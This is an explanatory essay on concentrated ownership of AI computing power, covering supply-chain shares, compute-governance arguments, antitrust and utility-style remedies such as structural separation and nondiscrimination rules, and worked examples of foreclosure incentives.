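# Public Compute and Antitrust as Responses to Concentrated Control of AI Computing Power

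## Computing power, who owns it, and three ways to respond

A few companies own most of the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence. Critics of this arrangement propose two remedies, public compute and antitrust enforcement. "Compute" means the chips, software and data centres that AI models need, and also the amount of calculation the models do. Public compute is computing power that a government owns, funds or allocates for purposes the market underserves, such as university research. Antitrust law, which most countries outside the US call competition law, restrains mergers and business conduct that reduce competition. Both remedies would give more independent parties a large supply of compute. Some researchers who study the dangers of AI would rather keep the number of owners small, because a government can supervise ten owners more easily than a thousand.

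### Training a model and running it

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. An AI model consists mostly of parameters, numerical values that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error of each prediction and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Running the finished model, called inference, calculates outputs without changing the parameters.

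For language models a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest AI supercomputer that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, recorded in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. Its 200,000 chips had a rated speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that speed the training run would take a little over eight hours, though real clusters fall well short of their rating and a day is more realistic.

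A single answer from a model takes almost no compute by comparison, but companies produce billions of answers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. An AI lab (a company or institute that trains its own large models) therefore needs compute all the time. Without it, the lab could not build its next model or serve the customers of its current one.

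### From chip to application

Compute reaches users through a chain of suppliers, and one to three firms dominate most stages of it. Nvidia leads in chip design. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that Nvidia's processors provide over 60 percent of total AI computing capacity. Chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres provide much of the rest.

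Nvidia owns no chip factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and by July 2026 AI chips brought in about a third of its revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips also need fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC is considering making memory too, at the request of Nvidia, its biggest customer, according to reporting by The Information relayed in a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

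Most AI labs rent chips from cloud providers rather than buying many of their own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China, and Oracle and CoreWeave are smaller suppliers with large AI customers. At the next stage, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX acquired it) train frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. The last stage is applications. OpenAI's products, chiefly ChatGPT, serve around a billion people. Google puts AI-written summaries into its search engine, and many software companies pay a lab for each call to its model.

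Google designs chips, rents out compute, trains models and sells applications. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one company operates at several stages of a supply chain. Vertical integration matters more when an input is scarce, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that American AI companies cannot get enough AI chips.

### Who owns the compute

AI chips vary in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. As *AI Chip Owners* explains, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that, on this measure, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

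According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, including almost 4 million in chips of its own design. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading American owners. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity Chinese firms rent abroad. Where chips are located can differ from who owns them, since companies build data centres outside their home countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of all AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China.

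In these figures, the labs that train frontier models mostly rent their compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each of five labs used in December 2025 and where it came from.

| Lab | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
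| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total at around 20 million, so this is under a third. The rest does other work, such as choosing the advertisements and posts people see on Google and Meta, or serving other cloud customers.

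All these numbers are estimates based on company disclosures, analysts' reports and data-centre capacity, and a significant minority of the world's chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list separately. The estimates also go out of date quickly. The capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a share from the end of 2025 describes a much smaller stock than exists now.

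Governments and universities once owned the leading machines. In 2019 the top AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which cost about $200 million, compared with an estimated $7 billion for Colossus. In a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers compiled by Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of total performance rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15, and the remainder had mixed ownership. Epoch AI calculates that the total computing power of public clusters still grew 1.8-fold a year, but that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold.

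The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and the gaps are probably not random. Governments publish details of their machines more readily than companies do, so the true private share is likely even higher than the dataset shows. The figures also stop in March 2025, and the newer chip-ownership data has no separate category for governments or universities.

### What a concentration index leaves out

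Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. Take four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their market share alone would. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US authorities classified markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, 900 would replace their squares of 400 and 100, raising the index to 3,400.

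How concentrated AI compute is depends heavily on the stage being measured. Nvidia's 60 percent share of chip design alone adds 3,600 to the index. Ownership of the chips looks much less concentrated. Google's quarter adds 625, and the other four large owners add at least 529, the figure if they split their 46 percent evenly, so the total is at least about 1,150. Ownership is also not quite a market. Meta owns a great deal of compute but has no cloud business, so an authority investigating cloud prices would exclude it, and the index for the remaining firms would be higher.

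A different problem arises when one firm operates at several stages. Suppose the cloud provider with 40 percent in the example buys an AI lab. No cloud company's market share changes and the number of labs stays the same, so the cloud index stays at 3,000 and the index for models doesn't change either. But the cloud provider now rents chips to labs that compete with its own, and it has a reason to charge them more or to serve them last when chips run short. Antitrust lawyers call it foreclosure when a company denies a rival an input the rival needs or offers it on worse terms.

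Google rents compute to Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Google's. SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A supplier that forecloses a rival loses the rent that rival pays, so an incentive to foreclose is not evidence that foreclosure has occurred. Whether the rent outweighs the advantage of a weaker competitor depends on prices and contracts, and cannot be determined from market shares alone.

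### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

People who want to supervise AI see an opportunity in the same concentration. The standard statement of their case is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. It argues that four properties of compute together make it a better point of intervention than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

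Outsiders can detect the computing power used for frontier training because it takes thousands of specialized chips, housed in large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Satellite images usually show such a site, and its builder needs permits and a grid connection. But an observer who finds a data centre cannot tell which models run inside it without information from the operator. Companies can also divide a training run among several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

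Computing power is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. Capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to anyone else. But anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Restrictions on physical goods can be evaded too. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls.

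Regulators can also quantify compute by counting chips and looking up each chip's speed, memory and bandwidth. No comparable unit exists for a research team's talent. But the quantity of compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of FLOP, so any fixed threshold loses its meaning over time. Sastry and colleagues describe training compute as only a rough proxy for what an AI model can do.

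The remaining property is the concentrated supply chain, which strengthens the other three. With one dominant chip designer and one dominant manufacturer, a government can learn where most advanced chips go by asking very few companies, and it can stop deliveries through those same companies.

### Three responses

The first response is monitoring, through rules or technology that let a government see who uses large amounts of compute and for what. Sastry and colleagues discuss compulsory reports from cloud providers and AI labs, an international registry of chips, and technical methods for checking what a data centre is calculating without exposing a customer's secrets. In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Colossus would perform in just under six days at its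 rated speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Monitoring doesn't change who owns the compute. It works best when a few firms control the chips and the clouds, because each firm can report on many customers. Its drawbacks include risks to privacy and the danger that spies will target the collected information.

Centralization goes further and would deliberately place frontier development in one project or very few. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the possible uses of compute policy without endorsing it, and they say they differ widely on which of their listed mechanisms would be desirable. The case for centralization is that competition may lead labs to shorten their safety tests. A single project would have no rival and only one set of secrets to guard. This argument depends on the government, or group of governments, behind the project being able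 to keep others from assembling enough chips to start their own. It also depends on whoever runs the project using it well. Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute.

The third response is to spread compute by increasing the number of independent parties that own large amounts of it or can use it. Antitrust scholars and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, regard the concentration of compute as a harm in itself. The measures they favor include blocking mergers, barring cloud providers from owning AI labs, and requiring those providers to serve all customers on equal terms. Some of them want regulators to act before any collapse in AI investment. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that such a collapse could otherwise let the dominant firms absorb their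 weakened rivals.

Governments can also spread compute by supplying it. The US, the UK and the EU all run programmes that give researchers access to AI hardware, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, according to the European think tank interface. Five sites of that minimum size would hold about a tenth of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Governments can buy credits from Amazon or Microsoft, which lets them start at once without a new institution but sends more money to the largest cloud providers. Building their own machines takes longer but adds a new owner of compute.

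Monitoring relies on compute being concentrated, and centralization would concentrate it further, while antitrust and public supply try to spread it out. A government concerned about both AI risk and corporate power therefore has to ask whether it can spread compute without losing the few control points that monitoring depends on.

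## Why critics call concentrated compute a harm in itself

A government could supervise the current owners of compute, so anyone who wants to spread compute more widely has to explain what is wrong with a few companies owning it. Vipra and West gave a detailed answer in *Computational Power and AI*, published by the AI Now Institute in September 2023. They argued that control of compute determines who can build AI, what kind of AI they build and who profits from it.

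### Scarce chips and the companies that own them

Critics start with the amount of compute that leading models need. Large-scale models used on average about 100 times as much compute as other AI models of the same period. Bigger models performed better, so a company that wanted to compete at the frontier had to train a model larger than the best existing one. Vipra and West estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 probably cost more than $100 million, including the trial runs before the final one.

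Chips were so scarce that money alone did not secure them. Nvidia chose which cloud providers got its H100 first, and even Microsoft reportedly rationed hardware among its own teams. A start-up could ask a large technology company for computing credits or a contract, or build on a model hosted by someone else, usually on those same companies' servers. Vipra and West explain much of the industry's history by the need for compute. OpenAI began as a nonprofit but adopted a for-profit structure to pay for compute, which later led to a $10 billion investment from Microsoft. DeepMind sold itself to Google mainly for the same reason. Universities fell far behind, and the largest academic model of recent years used 1 percent of the compute of the largest industrial one.

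The two authors borrow an idea from the computer scientist Sara Hooker when they discuss what kind of AI gets built. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. Researchers long neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, because the machines of the time ran them badly. Graphics chips, which engineers had designed for images, turned out to be good at many small calculations at once. Neural networks took off when researchers combined such hardware with data from the web and the resources of large technology companies. Hooker expects that as chips become more specialized, pursuing ideas that don't suit them will cost more and more.

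The hardware lottery does not require a monopolist, since a thousand small owners of the same chip would push research in the same direction. Vipra and West connect it to ownership through incentives. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have spent large sums on data centres that are profitable when customers run very large models, so they gain from a research field that keeps demanding scale. This is plausible, but they also gain from efficiency, because a more efficient model lets them serve more customers with the same chips. Vipra and West themselves describe fierce competition over efficiency among the largest companies, and cite an OpenAI estimate that by 2020 better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a 2012 model to one forty-fourth of the original amount.

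Owners of a scarce input can profit by collecting rents, payments above what they would need to keep supplying it. Lock-in protects those rents. Many developers have built their tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming software for its own chips, so a lab that switches to another chip designer has to rework its software and retrain its engineers. Some AI companies avoided chips designed by cloud providers because they feared similar lock-in. Amazon, a cloud provider, also runs Bedrock, a marketplace where it sells access to other companies' models alongside its own.

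Vipra and West add two dangers that reach beyond the industry's customers. When much of the economy depends on a few cloud providers, each provider becomes a single point of failure. The US Treasury warned in 2023 that an incident at one of them could cascade through the financial sector. Vipra and West also argue that the owners of compute gain political influence, which they consider the most worrying effect.

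AI Now uses the term "toxic competition" for another effect, in which cloud companies rush AI products to market before they are ready because an early lead draws customers to their cloud. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, describe signs of such a race. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google ended its long-standing practice of publishing AI research freely and began holding papers back until it had turned the work into products. But it is odd to blame a race on a lack of competitors, since ten independent cloud companies could run the same race, perhaps faster. Vipra and West attribute the rush to companies that own both a cloud and a model, and they expect that separating the two businesses would remove the incentive. Separation would remove the incentive to win cloud customers, but a lab would still want to be first.

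### AI Now's doubts about public compute

The AI Now Institute took a more political tone in *Artificial Power* (2025). In early 2023, Stability AI and Inflection AI had looked like serious challengers, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two years later, the institute counted Microsoft, Google, Meta and xAI as the main players, with OpenAI and Anthropic dependent on backing from the large technology companies. It argued that people should ask whether the unaccountable power of OpenAI and Microsoft is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

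The institute says its objection holds whether or not the technology works. It also claimed that AI often doesn't work and that there was no prospect of a profitable use. The commercial claim now looks wrong, because the leading labs' revenue has grown very quickly since then. The objection to unaccountable power still holds despite that error, and successful products arguably make it more pressing, because more people come to depend on the companies that sell them.

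The AI Now Institute objects to private control of compute, but it has also been wary of public compute from the start. Vipra and West warned in 2023 that giving researchers access to computing power would not by itself change the market that produced the concentration. In the closing chapter of *Artificial Power*, AI Now calls existing proposals for public AI "ripe for capture" and gives the US National AI Research Resource as its main example. It argues that a public programme trying to build ever larger models must buy from the companies that already dominate the supply, and so sends public money to them.

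As an alternative, the AI Now Institute proposes a public agenda for innovation that does not put AI at the centre. Governments would hire technical experts who are free to conclude that AI is the wrong tool for a problem. They would also fund research that the market neglects and non-AI technologies such as secure communications. Public investment in AI should not depend on private industry, end up under its control, or go to military projects. The institute also distinguishes the public interest from the interest of the nation-state, so in its view a large government-owned cluster could still fail to serve the public interest if it were used mainly for national security.

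The institute supports public compute conditionally. It thinks campaigners should press for community benefits from New York's Empire AI, a computing consortium of the state's research institutions, and from a proposed public cluster at the University of California. It also credits the American programme with giving more than three hundred university researchers and others access to resources they might otherwise have lacked. But it rejects the assumption, common among advocates of public compute, that the public mainly needs its own share of what the large labs have.

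### Market structure, resilience and democracy

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) call for more innovation in AI and argue that concentration will produce less. They don't object to large-scale AI itself. Their main concern is market structure, especially companies that supply an input to businesses they also compete with. Such a supplier can favor its own products, copy a customer's idea or buy the customer early. In 2019, for instance, Amazon launched a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB. They also cite economists who have modelled a "kill zone", a range of products in which investors won't fund start-ups because a dominant platform would probably crush them.

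Critics also worry that concentrated compute is less resilient. A war or natural disaster could halt chip production at TSMC, and a cyberattack on one cloud provider could take down dozens of AI applications and the services that rely on them. Customers couldn't easily switch to another provider, because the clouds are not built to work together. Narechania and Sitaraman extend the point to AI models. If hospitals everywhere used a single model for certain diagnoses, a flaw in its training data would produce the same misdiagnosis in all of them.

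Critics fear that concentration could harm democracy in two ways. A few model providers could shape which information people see, and these companies and their shareholders could use their wealth to influence policy, including policy unrelated to AI. Vipra and Korinek give the example of Google, Microsoft and others lobbying the EU to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models rather than the companies that make them.

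The law professors, more willing than AI Now to make concessions, say it is not obvious that ASML has abused its monopoly on chip-printing machines. They also leave open whether chip design and cloud computing work better within one company. They compare the latter question to an earlier dispute over cable broadband, in which cable companies said they had to control both the wires and the internet service for the service to work well. Outsiders struggled then, as they do now, to tell engineering reasons from commercial ones.

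The Open Markets Institute, an American antimonopoly group, called monopoly a threat in the title of its November 2023 report, *AI in the Public Interest: Confronting the Monopoly Threat*. The institute also influenced AI Now's work. Vipra and West cite the institute's founder, Barry Lynn, where they recommend studying how governments once used nondiscrimination rules against monopolies over critical infrastructure. They also thank Max von Thun, another member of the institute, for pointing out that subsidies for chip factories can strengthen the dominant manufacturer even when they spread production across more countries.

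### If the owners behaved well

These critics often conflate three claims. The first is that concentration causes measurable harms, such as high prices or outages. The second is that it gives the owners a standing power to harm others, whether or not they use it. The third, which some critics imply, is that so few private owners should not control such an important resource even if they never abuse it. The second and third claims could apply even to a cloud company that charged every customer a fair price, treated competing labs exactly as it treated its own, and never lobbied.

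Many of the measurable harms, including excessive prices, favoritism and copying, would disappear if the owners of compute behaved well. Outages and most of the hardware lottery would remain. An earthquake in Taiwan would stop TSMC's factories however fairly the company treated its clients. Rules about conduct can't make a supply chain more resilient, and adding cloud companies that all buy chips made by TSMC wouldn't help much if its factories failed.

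Critics offer few measurements of these harms. Narechania and Sitaraman report profit margins of about 30 percent for cloud providers such as Amazon. They also cite an Andreessen Horowitz estimate that fifty large software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own computing. Both figures describe cloud computing in general rather than AI computing specifically. The estimate comes from a venture capital firm that invests in software companies, and it doesn't show how much lower prices would be with more competitors. The critics use a theoretical model and some telling cases to argue that the kill zone keeps people from founding start-ups, but they don't count how many start-ups were lost this way.

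The complaint about standing power would still apply to a good owner, who can sell the company, change its chief executive or have a bad year. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination. They argue that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master can stop being kind at any time. The power also has effects while nobody uses it, because people who depend on an owner become careful. Vipra and West report that some AI start-ups rented computing power from Oracle because Oracle did not compete with them. When a US court considered forcing Google to sell its Chrome browser in 2025, the head of the AI search company Perplexity expressed interest in buying it and then, according to the AI Now Institute, took care not to antagonize Google.

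Compute owners' power over their customers can be reduced without changing who owns the chips. A long contract, a second supplier or a legal duty to serve everyone would each limit what an owner can do to its customers. AI Now calls the power of the large companies "unaccountable", which leaves open the possibility of a concentrated industry that is accountable.

The claim that concentration is wrong in itself applies even to owners who cannot misbehave. Suppose a regulator sets their prices and guarantees access, and backup systems cover every outage. A few boards of directors would still choose which kinds of AI get most of the world's computing power, and their shareholders would still collect the profits. AI Now objects to this on democratic grounds because it expects those choices to reshape work, schools and public services for people who had no say in them.

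That view is hard to confirm or refute with evidence. Someone who accepts private ownership of railways or pharmaceutical companies may see no reason to treat data centres differently. The objection also applies to governments. A state that owned all the compute would hold the same power as a private owner, including whatever chance AI offers of seizing political control, and citizens would have a say only if they could really direct the state. AI Now seems to accept this, since it distinguishes the public from the nation-state, so public ownership alone would not satisfy it.

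### The natural-monopoly reply

A market is a natural monopoly if one large company can serve it more cheaply than several smaller ones could, so breaking up that company wastes money. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses, tends toward natural monopoly. Jai Vipra published the paper with Korinek in the same month as the AI Now report, so the argument does not come from an opponent of the critics.

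Training a model is a fixed cost, which the company pays once however many customers it serves. Running the model adds a much smaller cost for each answer. The average cost of an answer is therefore

average cost = F / q + c,

where F is the cost of training, q the number of answers and c the cost of producing one more. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs 1 cent. A company that sells 10 billion answers spends 2 cents on each. If two companies each train a model and sell 5 billion answers, each of them spends 3 cents. The second training run has bought customers a choice of supplier, at an extra cost of $100 million.

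Vipra and Korinek say that a single producer would be efficient in an ideal world, because several companies training models for the same tasks duplicate costs. The market also tends toward concentration because one model can serve many industries, and early entrants have already secured scarce chips, data and engineers. They expect strong competition among less advanced models, since older chips are easier to get and smaller models need fewer chips.

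The argument is stronger the larger F is relative to other costs. If the example had 100 billion answers, one company would spend 1.1 cents per answer and two companies 1.2 cents, so the duplication would hardly matter. Running models has also become a large expense, and took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. But each new generation of frontier models has cost more to train, which raises F. The result so far is a small group of leading labs rather than a monopoly.

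The reply also applies more to models than to clouds. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but a cloud company that doubles its business needs roughly twice as many chips. Chip manufacturing fits the theory much better. Vipra and West put the cost of a new factory at more than $20 billion. They cite figures showing that the cost of making chips was growing by 11 percent a year and the cost of designing them by 24 percent, while the semiconductor market grew by 7 percent. If those rates continued, even a monopolist might eventually fail to recover its investment.

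The critics can accept all of this and still want intervention, because natural monopoly is a good argument against breaking up certain companies but a poor one for leaving them unregulated. Governments have long regulated electricity grids and railways because competition could not restrain them. Narechania and Sitaraman want to apply that body of law to AI, and Vipra and Korinek themselves conclude that producers of the most advanced models may need to be regulated like public utilities.

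### The consumer-welfare reply

Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly judged antitrust cases by their effect on consumers. Under this consumer-welfare standard, a company breaks the law when its conduct raises prices, reduces output or worsens products, but not merely by being large. Much of the critics' case falls outside this standard, because unused power does not raise prices and courts have no obvious way to weigh harm to democracy against a cheaper product. AI consumers have also done well by the usual measures, since the price of compute has fallen and companies have offered chatbots for free.

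Defenders of the standard doubt that a cloud company gains much by shutting out rival labs. Suppose an AI answer is worth 10 cents to customers and a lab's other costs are 4 cents. A monopolist in compute can charge the lab up to 6 cents whether or not it owns the lab. If an independent lab makes better answers, worth 12 cents, the monopolist can charge that lab 8 cents and would lose money by excluding it. Economists call this the one-monopoly-profit theory. In a 2004 case involving the phone company Verizon, the US Supreme Court raised a related concern, that forcing a company to share its infrastructure may discourage both that company and its rivals from building more.

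Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the theory has exceptions, which are likely to occur in AI. An owner may demand extra revenue from a successful application, which deters the next inventor. A supplier may also fear that a customer will become a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman cite reports that Nvidia preferred not to allocate many chips to companies that were trying to compete with it directly, as Google and Amazon do with their own chip designs. The theory fails in such cases because a weaker customer protects the supplier's main business.

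Critics also argue that low prices now are weak evidence that prices will stay low. Vipra and Korinek suspected in 2023 that free chatbots were a way to win market share before competitors could, although they noted that such a strategy is hard to prove. By the time prices rise, customers may have built their businesses around one provider. An antitrust case usually begins after the damage is done and can take years, so Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that shape the market in advance.

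Their answer is convincing where the harm is economic but delayed or hard to see, as when products are never developed. It does not show that judges should weigh political power in an antitrust case. The two professors would keep antitrust law to what it does well and leave the wider concerns to legislators and agencies, which answer to voters.

### New clouds and Chinese open-weight models

Another objection, based on events since 2023, is that the market is already opening. Nvidia gave CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, early access to the H100 in November 2022 and invested $100 million in it. CoreWeave then borrowed $2.3 billion with its chips as collateral. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each rented from more than one provider, which makes a lab much harder to exploit.

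The critics see dependence moving up the supply chain. Nvidia favored CoreWeave partly to weaken the large cloud companies, which design their own chips, so CoreWeave owed its start to a company with even more market power. Vipra and Korinek observe that this only shifts the incentive to integrate further upstream. The ownership figures also support the critics. Smaller owners grew between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the five largest grew faster. The leading labs have thus become less dependent on any one cloud company, while the largest companies as a group own a larger share of the world's compute than before.

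The Chinese labs are a more serious problem for the claim that owning compute decides who can build AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best trail the leading American models by only months. Yet Chinese companies together own only a small fraction of the world's AI compute. Even allowing for rented and smuggled chips, skilled engineers seem to need a far smaller share of the world's compute than American companies have to stay close behind the frontier. This fits Vipra and Korinek's expectation of strong competition just behind the frontier better than AI Now's picture of a closed industry.

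Narechania and Sitaraman anticipated the open-weight argument in general terms. They note that openness comes in degrees, and that some licences forbid uses that would threaten the company behind the model. Most importantly, a free model does not change who owns the chips and clouds. A hospital that downloads one no longer depends on OpenAI, but it still has to buy or rent chips, and a cloud provider can still charge for running the model.

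## How antitrust and utility rules would work on the AI supply chain

American law offers two ways to restrain a powerful supplier. Under antitrust law, government agencies and injured companies sue over a specific merger or practice. Utility law, which legislators developed for railways, telephones and electricity, sets standing rules for a whole industry before anyone has done harm. In 2023, Vipra and West drew on both to list seven remedies for concentrated compute. Narechania and Sitaraman took their remedies mainly from utility law. Both pairs recommend structural separation, which bars a company at one stage of a supply chain from owning a business at another, and nondiscrimination rules, which oblige a supplier to serve all customers, including rivals, on equal terms.

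### When refusing a rival pays

A cloud provider that owns an AI lab and turns away a competing lab loses the profit on the rental, but some of the competitor's customers then move to its own lab. Refusal pays when

diverted revenue × profit margin on that revenue > lost rental margin.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The competitor rents $1 billion of compute a year, and the provider earns a 40 percent margin on it, or $400 million. The competitor's own revenue is $3 billion. If the provider refuses to rent to the competitor and 30 percent of that revenue moves to the provider's lab, the lab gains $900 million in revenue and, at a 50 percent margin, $450 million in profit. The provider ends up $50 million better off. It would break even if just under 27 percent of the competitor's revenue moved.

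Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If the competitor can quickly rent from someone else, perhaps only 5 percent of its revenue moves, and the provider gives up $400 million to gain $75 million. A provider that owns only a quarter of the lab receives a quarter of the profit, about $113 million, and also loses by refusing. In a chip shortage, however, the provider can rent the same chips to another customer at the same price, so refusing the competitor costs nothing and is profitable if any revenue is diverted. The shortage also makes it harder for the competitor to find chips elsewhere, which increases the diversion.

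Separation removes the motive, because a provider that is barred from owning a lab would give up $400 million while the $450 million went to somebody else. Under a nondiscrimination rule, the provider keeps both businesses and could still gain $50 million by discriminating, but it would break the law by doing so. The rule deters only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a regulator that catches one violation in four would need to fine the provider more than $200 million each time.

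Separation can also fail, because a contract can replace ownership. The newly independent lab would still gain $450 million from its competitor's exclusion. It could pay the cloud provider $425 million to refuse the competitor, leaving both companies $25 million better off. A court could strike down such a contract, but only if someone discovered it. Narechania and Sitaraman note that a separated supplier can still choose its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices. They therefore recommend adding nondiscrimination rules to separation where the supplier dominates its market.

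### Where the law could separate companies

Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, in which the US Congress barred railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, with an exception for timber. Congress wanted railways to offer all shippers equal service instead of favoring their own coal mines. Such a rule is appealing because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. But railways still disputed what the rule covered, and in 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, as long as the mining company was a genuinely separate corporation.

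Vipra and West would separate companies at three points in the supply chain. One of their proposals, meant to prevent lock-in to any one provider's cloud, would separate cloud provision from chip design. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up the teams that design their own AI chips. This risks strengthening Nvidia, since Google's and Amazon's chips are its main competition. An independent company selling Google's designs to every cloud might compete with Nvidia more effectively than Google does, but it would lose Google as a guaranteed first customer. Narechania and Sitaraman leave open whether to separate chips from clouds. They would let one company own both if regulators conclude that the two work better together, but would separate them from everything above them in the supply chain.

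A rule that bound only cloud providers would also overlook chipmakers that expand into cloud services. In 2023 Nvidia used the promise of its scarce H100 chips to lease servers in Microsoft, Google and Oracle data centres, then rented those servers to AI developers at a premium.

Another proposal, aimed at Nvidia, would separate chip hardware from the software that runs on it. An independent owner of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, would have a strong incentive to make it work well on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Vipra and West would also accept a milder rule requiring some interoperability, and they suggest competition authorities could ban the default bundling of chips with software.

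Separating CUDA from Nvidia's chips would be difficult because CUDA is valuable for its close fit with them. Vipra and West describe PyTorch, a programming framework that Meta created, as the alternative. It runs on many companies' chips but is optimized for none of them. A court would also have to decide which layers of code count as software and which belong to the chip, and decide again whenever Nvidia redesigned either.

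Both pairs of writers most emphasize separating AI models from the cloud. Under this rule, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could rent out compute but could not train models that compete with their customers' models. Narechania and Sitaraman compare this to electricity, which a utility sells for any use. They expect that cloud providers would then focus on improving their clouds.

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, part of a later set of proposals on data centres, goes further. It proposes that the federal government consider making large technology companies divest their cloud businesses and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. Nvidia had invested in several by 2023, including Inflection and Cohere. The toolkit also raises the possibility of barring large technology companies from owning energy companies and data centres,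 and of keeping foundation model developers out of other AI markets. Read literally, that last idea could stop OpenAI from selling ChatGPT, an application built on its models.

Companies will restructure to fit whatever rule legislators choose. If the law banned companies from both running a cloud business and developing models, Google could comply by closing its cloud business and keeping Google DeepMind. Anthropic would then lose one of its main suppliers, and the market for rented compute would shrink. Banning model developers from owning data centres would prevent this, but another company would have to buy the buildings and chips. Legislators would also have to decide how large a stake in a lab counts as ownership, the question that weakened the Hepburn Act.

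Separation may also destroy efficiencies. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped the relationships among 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain and asked why so many had formed close ties. Labs wanted guaranteed compute for large training runs, and Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer that ranked among the five most powerful in the world. Companies that do research together also avoid renegotiating at every step and can keep their work secret. ASML developed its extreme-ultraviolet machines in partnership with three of its customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Aguirre considers that partnership essential to the technology, and a strict ban on ties between stages might have prevented it. Aguirre presents these explanations as hypotheses that need testing and does not estimate how much efficiency separation would destroy.

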